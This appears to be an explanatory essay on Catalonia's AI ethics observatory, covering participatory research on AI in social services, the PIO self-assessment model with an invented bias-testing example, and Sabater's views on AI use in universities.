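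The second claim was that developers increasingly use demographic data to improve such systems. Errors in that data can therefore have more serious effects than a wrong percentage in a census table. If a benefits system has poor data on a group, for example, its members may lose money they are entitled to.

The observatory's first large report, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics and Society* (2021), took a broader view. According to the contents list in Econsalut's *AI everywhere (6)* (2021), a post on a health economics blog, the first half reviews the specialised literature on the main ethical principles, the risks, public attitudes, institutional and corporate responses, and the EU's proposed AI law. The second half is a qualitative study of expert opinion. The experts came from Catalonia's AI sector, according to DS4DS's *Artificial intelligence, ethics and society* (2021), a post on a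 blog at La Salle, part of Ramon Llull University. The post singles out Elisabet Golobardes, now a vice-rector of that university and a member of the observatory's advisory board. Interviewing insiders is a good way to learn what specialists worry about, but it reveals little about the people the systems assess.

### AI in Catalan social services

Sabater took part in AI FORA ("Artificial Intelligence for Assessment"), an international project on AI used to decide who receives public social services. The German foundation VolkswagenStiftung funded the project, which covered nine countries, including Spain, Estonia, India and Nigeria. Ahrweiler, the sociologist who edited its first volume of results, *Participatory Artificial Intelligence in Public Social Services* (2025), describes the sorting of applicants there in almost the same words as the summary of Sabater's seminar. AI FORA began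 during the Covid-19 pandemic, so the seminar probably grew out of the project.

Sabater wrote a chapter on ethics for that volume with Gerhard Kruip and Elisabeth Späth. They start from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a free discussion. They also use Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, which has two forms. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives a speaker too little credit because of prejudice, as when an official doubts a claimant because of the claimant's origins. In hermeneutical injustice, people cannot make sense of what has happened to them because their society lacks the concepts, as with sexual harassment before the term existed. Kruip, Späth and Sabater fear that AI could make hermeneutical injustice worse, because claimants would have less time to explain themselves and officials would be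 using software that had largely settled the outcome beforehand. They conclude that researchers should involve vulnerable groups directly.

The Catalan case study, by Sabater, Beatriz López, Roger Campdepadrós and Cristina Sánchez, attempted to do this. They used participatory action research, in which researchers study a practice with the people involved in it and try to improve it.

They first reviewed the systems already in use. Barcelona City Council uses DPR, which reads social workers' notes, classifies the problem and the request, and suggests a response. The council trained it on 300,000 interviews. Catalonia's employment service uses AI to predict a jobseeker's chances of finding work. The review also includes looser examples of AI, such as Sumar, a data project in Girona that the four researchers concede is not yet AI.

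The team then held two meetings. The first was on 6 May 2022 at Montserrat Abbey, because AI FORA used Benedictine monasteries as "safe spaces" for its discussions. Fifteen local people attended: seven social workers and service providers, three policymakers, two AI technologists and three social scientists. The second was on 4 May 2023 in a medium-sized city that already had AI projects in its social services. Ten local participants and 24 academics from several countries split into four groups to discuss resource allocation, early intervention, evaluation and collaboration. Before the meetings, the team ran two serious games, designed for research or training. One simulated decisions on unemployment benefits, and the other simulated how help is allocated to people with several complex needs.

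At Montserrat, participants hoped that AI would reduce paperwork and leave social workers more time with clients. They thought it could also find patterns in interviews and case notes that staff have no time to read in bulk. Their main worry was bias, because the systems learn from historical records in which marginalised groups are often poorly represented. They discussed privacy, limited internet access among older and poorer people, and the risk that social workers would stop using their own judgement.

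The most useful exchange at the second meeting was about prediction. A social scientist pointed out that the correlations a model finds may not be causal. For example, if families who move house often are also more likely to need emergency help, discouraging them from moving might not reduce emergencies, because insecure work could be causing both. Social workers raised a related objection, that people can treat a prediction based on someone's past as if it settled what that person will do or need.

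Sabater and the other three researchers concluded that organisations should review their ethical standards regularly and combine AI with human judgement. They also suggested that some public bodies adopt AI because others have, out of a "fear of missing out". That is plausible, but they quote no participant who said it, so it remains a hypothesis.

The study is a useful record of professional opinion, but it did not test any working system, so it cannot show whether DPR, for example, makes good suggestions or treats groups equally. The invited technology suppliers and funding bodies did not come to either meeting, so nobody was there to answer for the products. Claimants were also poorly represented, which is a serious gap by the standard in Sabater's own ethics chapter. The researchers say that migrants' organisations and workers' advocacy groups took part, but their breakdown of the Montserrat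 group has no separate category for these or for people who receive services.

Sabater, Campdepadrós and colleagues presented the case to European sociologists in Porto in August 2024, in a talk titled *Supporting the Development of AI through Participatory Action Research*. The project then moved on to agent-based models, computer simulations in which each claimant, social worker or office follows its own rules. Researchers can change one rule, such as who goes first in the queue, and see who gains and who loses before any real claimant is affected. The results are useful only if the model's assumptions about how people behave are sound. *Participatory Modelling and Simulation to Improve AI-based Public Social Services* (Ahrweiler and Gilbert, 2026) includes two chapters that Sabater co-wrote, one on modelling for social services and one on lessons for policy.

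### How the PIO model works

The PIO (principles, indicators and observables) model is the observatory's best-known product and is meant for organisations that develop, supply or use AI. A principle such as privacy is too general to check directly, so the model breaks it down into indicators and then into things a person can observe, such as a document or a test result.

There are seven principles: transparency and explainability, justice and equity, safety and non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and accountability, privacy, autonomy, and sustainability.

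An organisation starts with a preliminary assessment that places its system in one of the risk categories of the EU AI Act. If the Act bans the use, the process stops there. Otherwise the organisation answers questions on each principle, more than 130 in all according to OEIAC's annual report, *Memòria d'activitats 2025*. It then receives results for each principle in traffic-light colours, a risk matrix and suggestions for improvement. Sabater Coll says the observatory links these suggestions to contract clauses, which the organisation can adapt and propose to its suppliers.

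Here is how one question might work, with invented wording and figures. A town council wants to use software to screen applications for housing aid. Under justice and equity, it must say whether it has checked that errors are equally common in different groups. The indicator is the difference in error rates, and the observable is a test report with separate results for each group. The supplier says the software wrongly rejects only 5% of eligible applicants. In a test on 1,000 eligible people, it wrongly rejects 50, which matches the supplier's figure. But it rejects 36 of 900 people from the majority (4%) and 14 of 100 from a minority (14%), so the error rate is more than three times as high for the minority.

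A council without such a report should answer no. The model would then give it the relevant law, a real or hypothetical example, and a clause requiring the supplier to detect and reduce bias. The AI Act generally treats software that decides on essential public benefits as high-risk, so the council would also learn about two further duties. One is a conformity assessment, to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The other is a fundamental rights impact assessment, whose results go to the national authority.

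The legal material belongs to a later version of the model, called "obligations and rights", which replaced a trial version. In the 2025 report the OEIAC dates the new version's launch to "last June", which must mean June 2024, since staff were already training people to use it in January 2025. The new version keeps the seven principles and adds the preliminary assessment, the clauses and two searchable catalogues, one of laws and recommendations and one of examples.

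OEIAC devoted its 2024 seminars to how law and ethics can differ, arguing that organisations sometimes need to go beyond legal requirements to meet people's needs. A questionnaire that combines the two is convenient, but users may find it hard to tell legal duties from good advice. The catalogue of laws helps by linking each question to the legal article it is based on.

The observatory presented the health version on 23 May 2025 and the education version on 11 June. About 50 people attended each presentation. Both versions give developers checklists covering a system's data, likely harms, testing and the points at which people rely on its output.

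Attendance is also the main evidence of how widely organisations use the model. In 2025 the observatory trained 10 people from Girona's rural tourism association, 15 from the legal cooperative Col·lectiu Ronda, 35 employees of the SURT foundation and 70 teachers at a private school in Girona. Broader sessions on responsible AI or the AI Act drew larger audiences, including 300 people at each of two online workshops for the cooperative bank Caixa d'Enginyers. In November, staff met the regional government of Cork, in Ireland, to introduce the model there. The annual report gives no number of completed self-assessments, so it is unclear how many of these people used the tool, or whether any changed or abandoned a system as a result.

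### What self-assessment cannot establish

A self-assessment depends on the honesty and knowledge of the person who fills it in. The town council could say, perhaps sincerely, that it had tested for bias when its only evidence was the supplier's 5% figure. Even accurate answers describe an organisation's procedures more than the effects on the people it assesses. To measure those effects, an outside examiner would need access to the system and its data, and would preferably follow up the people the system had rejected.

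OEIAC accepts part of this criticism. It states that using the model helps but is not enough to guarantee compliance with the AI Act or other laws. Sabater gave a fair defence of the model as a teaching tool when he said in Andorra that the aim was not only to "come out green" but also to learn which questions matter and make progress on them.

One of the observatory's stated aims is to start discussions on recognising or certifying organisations that apply the model successfully. A council gains nothing by overrating itself when it uses the questionnaire privately, but it would have a reason to do so if it wanted a certificate, so certification would need independent checks.

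In Resolution 921/XIV, the Catalan parliament asked for something stricter than self-assessment, urging the government to make sure that the observatory examined and approved any AI algorithm for the prison system before its use. The parliament's advisory council on science and technology repeated the request in a report approved in May 2025. The observatory cites this in its annual report, but its list of activities for 2025 includes no examination of a prison algorithm. It did evaluate a product that year for Mathew, an education start-up, at the company's request.

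Many organisations also know little about the AI they buy. In *Observar l'observatori de la intel·ligència artificial*, a newspaper column from 21 September, Tost (2026) asks what it can mean to govern tools that companies build thousands of kilometres away and that nobody outside fully understands. Tost was responding to the Catalan government's announcement of another observatory, on AI and the labour market. Tost thinks governments should still try, and calls the PIO model "very powerful", but qualifies the praise. The column's general doubt about governing such tools applies to the model too, because a council cannot answer detailed questions about software that its supplier will not explain.

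Sabater argues that institutions should use their purchasing power by telling suppliers that they will not buy a program unless it changes. The model's contract clauses require full documentation of a system's design, algorithms and decision-making. This could work with a local firm that depends on public contracts, but a single town or university has much less influence over a large American company, unless it buys jointly with others or the law already requires the company to disclose the information.

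### The case for responsible use in universities

Sabater gave his fullest account of his views in the Andorra lecture published in 2026. He probably delivered it on 21 November 2025, the date the observatory's annual report lists for a talk there on AI in higher education. He wants AI to become a "normal" technology, like a washing machine or a car. People use these without awe, but they know the basic rules and don't use them for everything.

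Sabater's central ethical claim is that AI systems are tools and cannot bear moral responsibility, so a person must make the decision. He also says the AI Act requires a person behind any automated decision, but the Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. His ethical claim does not depend on the law, and it is consistent with the worry at Montserrat about social workers who simply follow a recommendation.

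On the use of AI in universities, Sabater argues that a chatbot is useful only to someone who already knows enough about the subject to judge its answers. He cites error rates of 30 to 40% in some cases but doesn't name a model or a test, so the figure is a poor guide to current systems. His argument depends only on models making some mistakes that a beginner cannot spot. He also reminds teachers that language models are probabilistic, so students who ask the same model the same question on different devices may get different answers, and they need training to interpret the differences.

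Sabater praises chatbots for producing many examples of a difficult concept. Beginners need examples most but are the least able to tell good ones from bad, so he proposes that teachers first provide the foundations and then help students choose among the examples. He also suggests asking students to find a model's errors as an exercise.

His second reason for teaching the foundations first is that skills decline without practice, which he argues is as true of teachers and administrative staff as of students. He wants graduates who are good "with or without technology", and he advises people to do the work themselves first and then check it with the tool. One objection is that few graduates will have to work without AI, just as few accountants now add up columns by hand. Sabater would probably answer with his own comparison to arithmetic, that people who cannot add or multiply at all are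 helpless even with a calculator. The comparison supports a minimum of independent skill, but it does not settle how much of a degree should be taught and examined without AI.

On transparency, Sabater wants users to understand how a system used its data and reached its answer. For most commercial models, only the company could explain this, and perhaps not fully. He also wants teachers and administrators, as well as students, to record their use of AI. This is much easier to achieve, because a university can require it immediately, whatever the supplier discloses.
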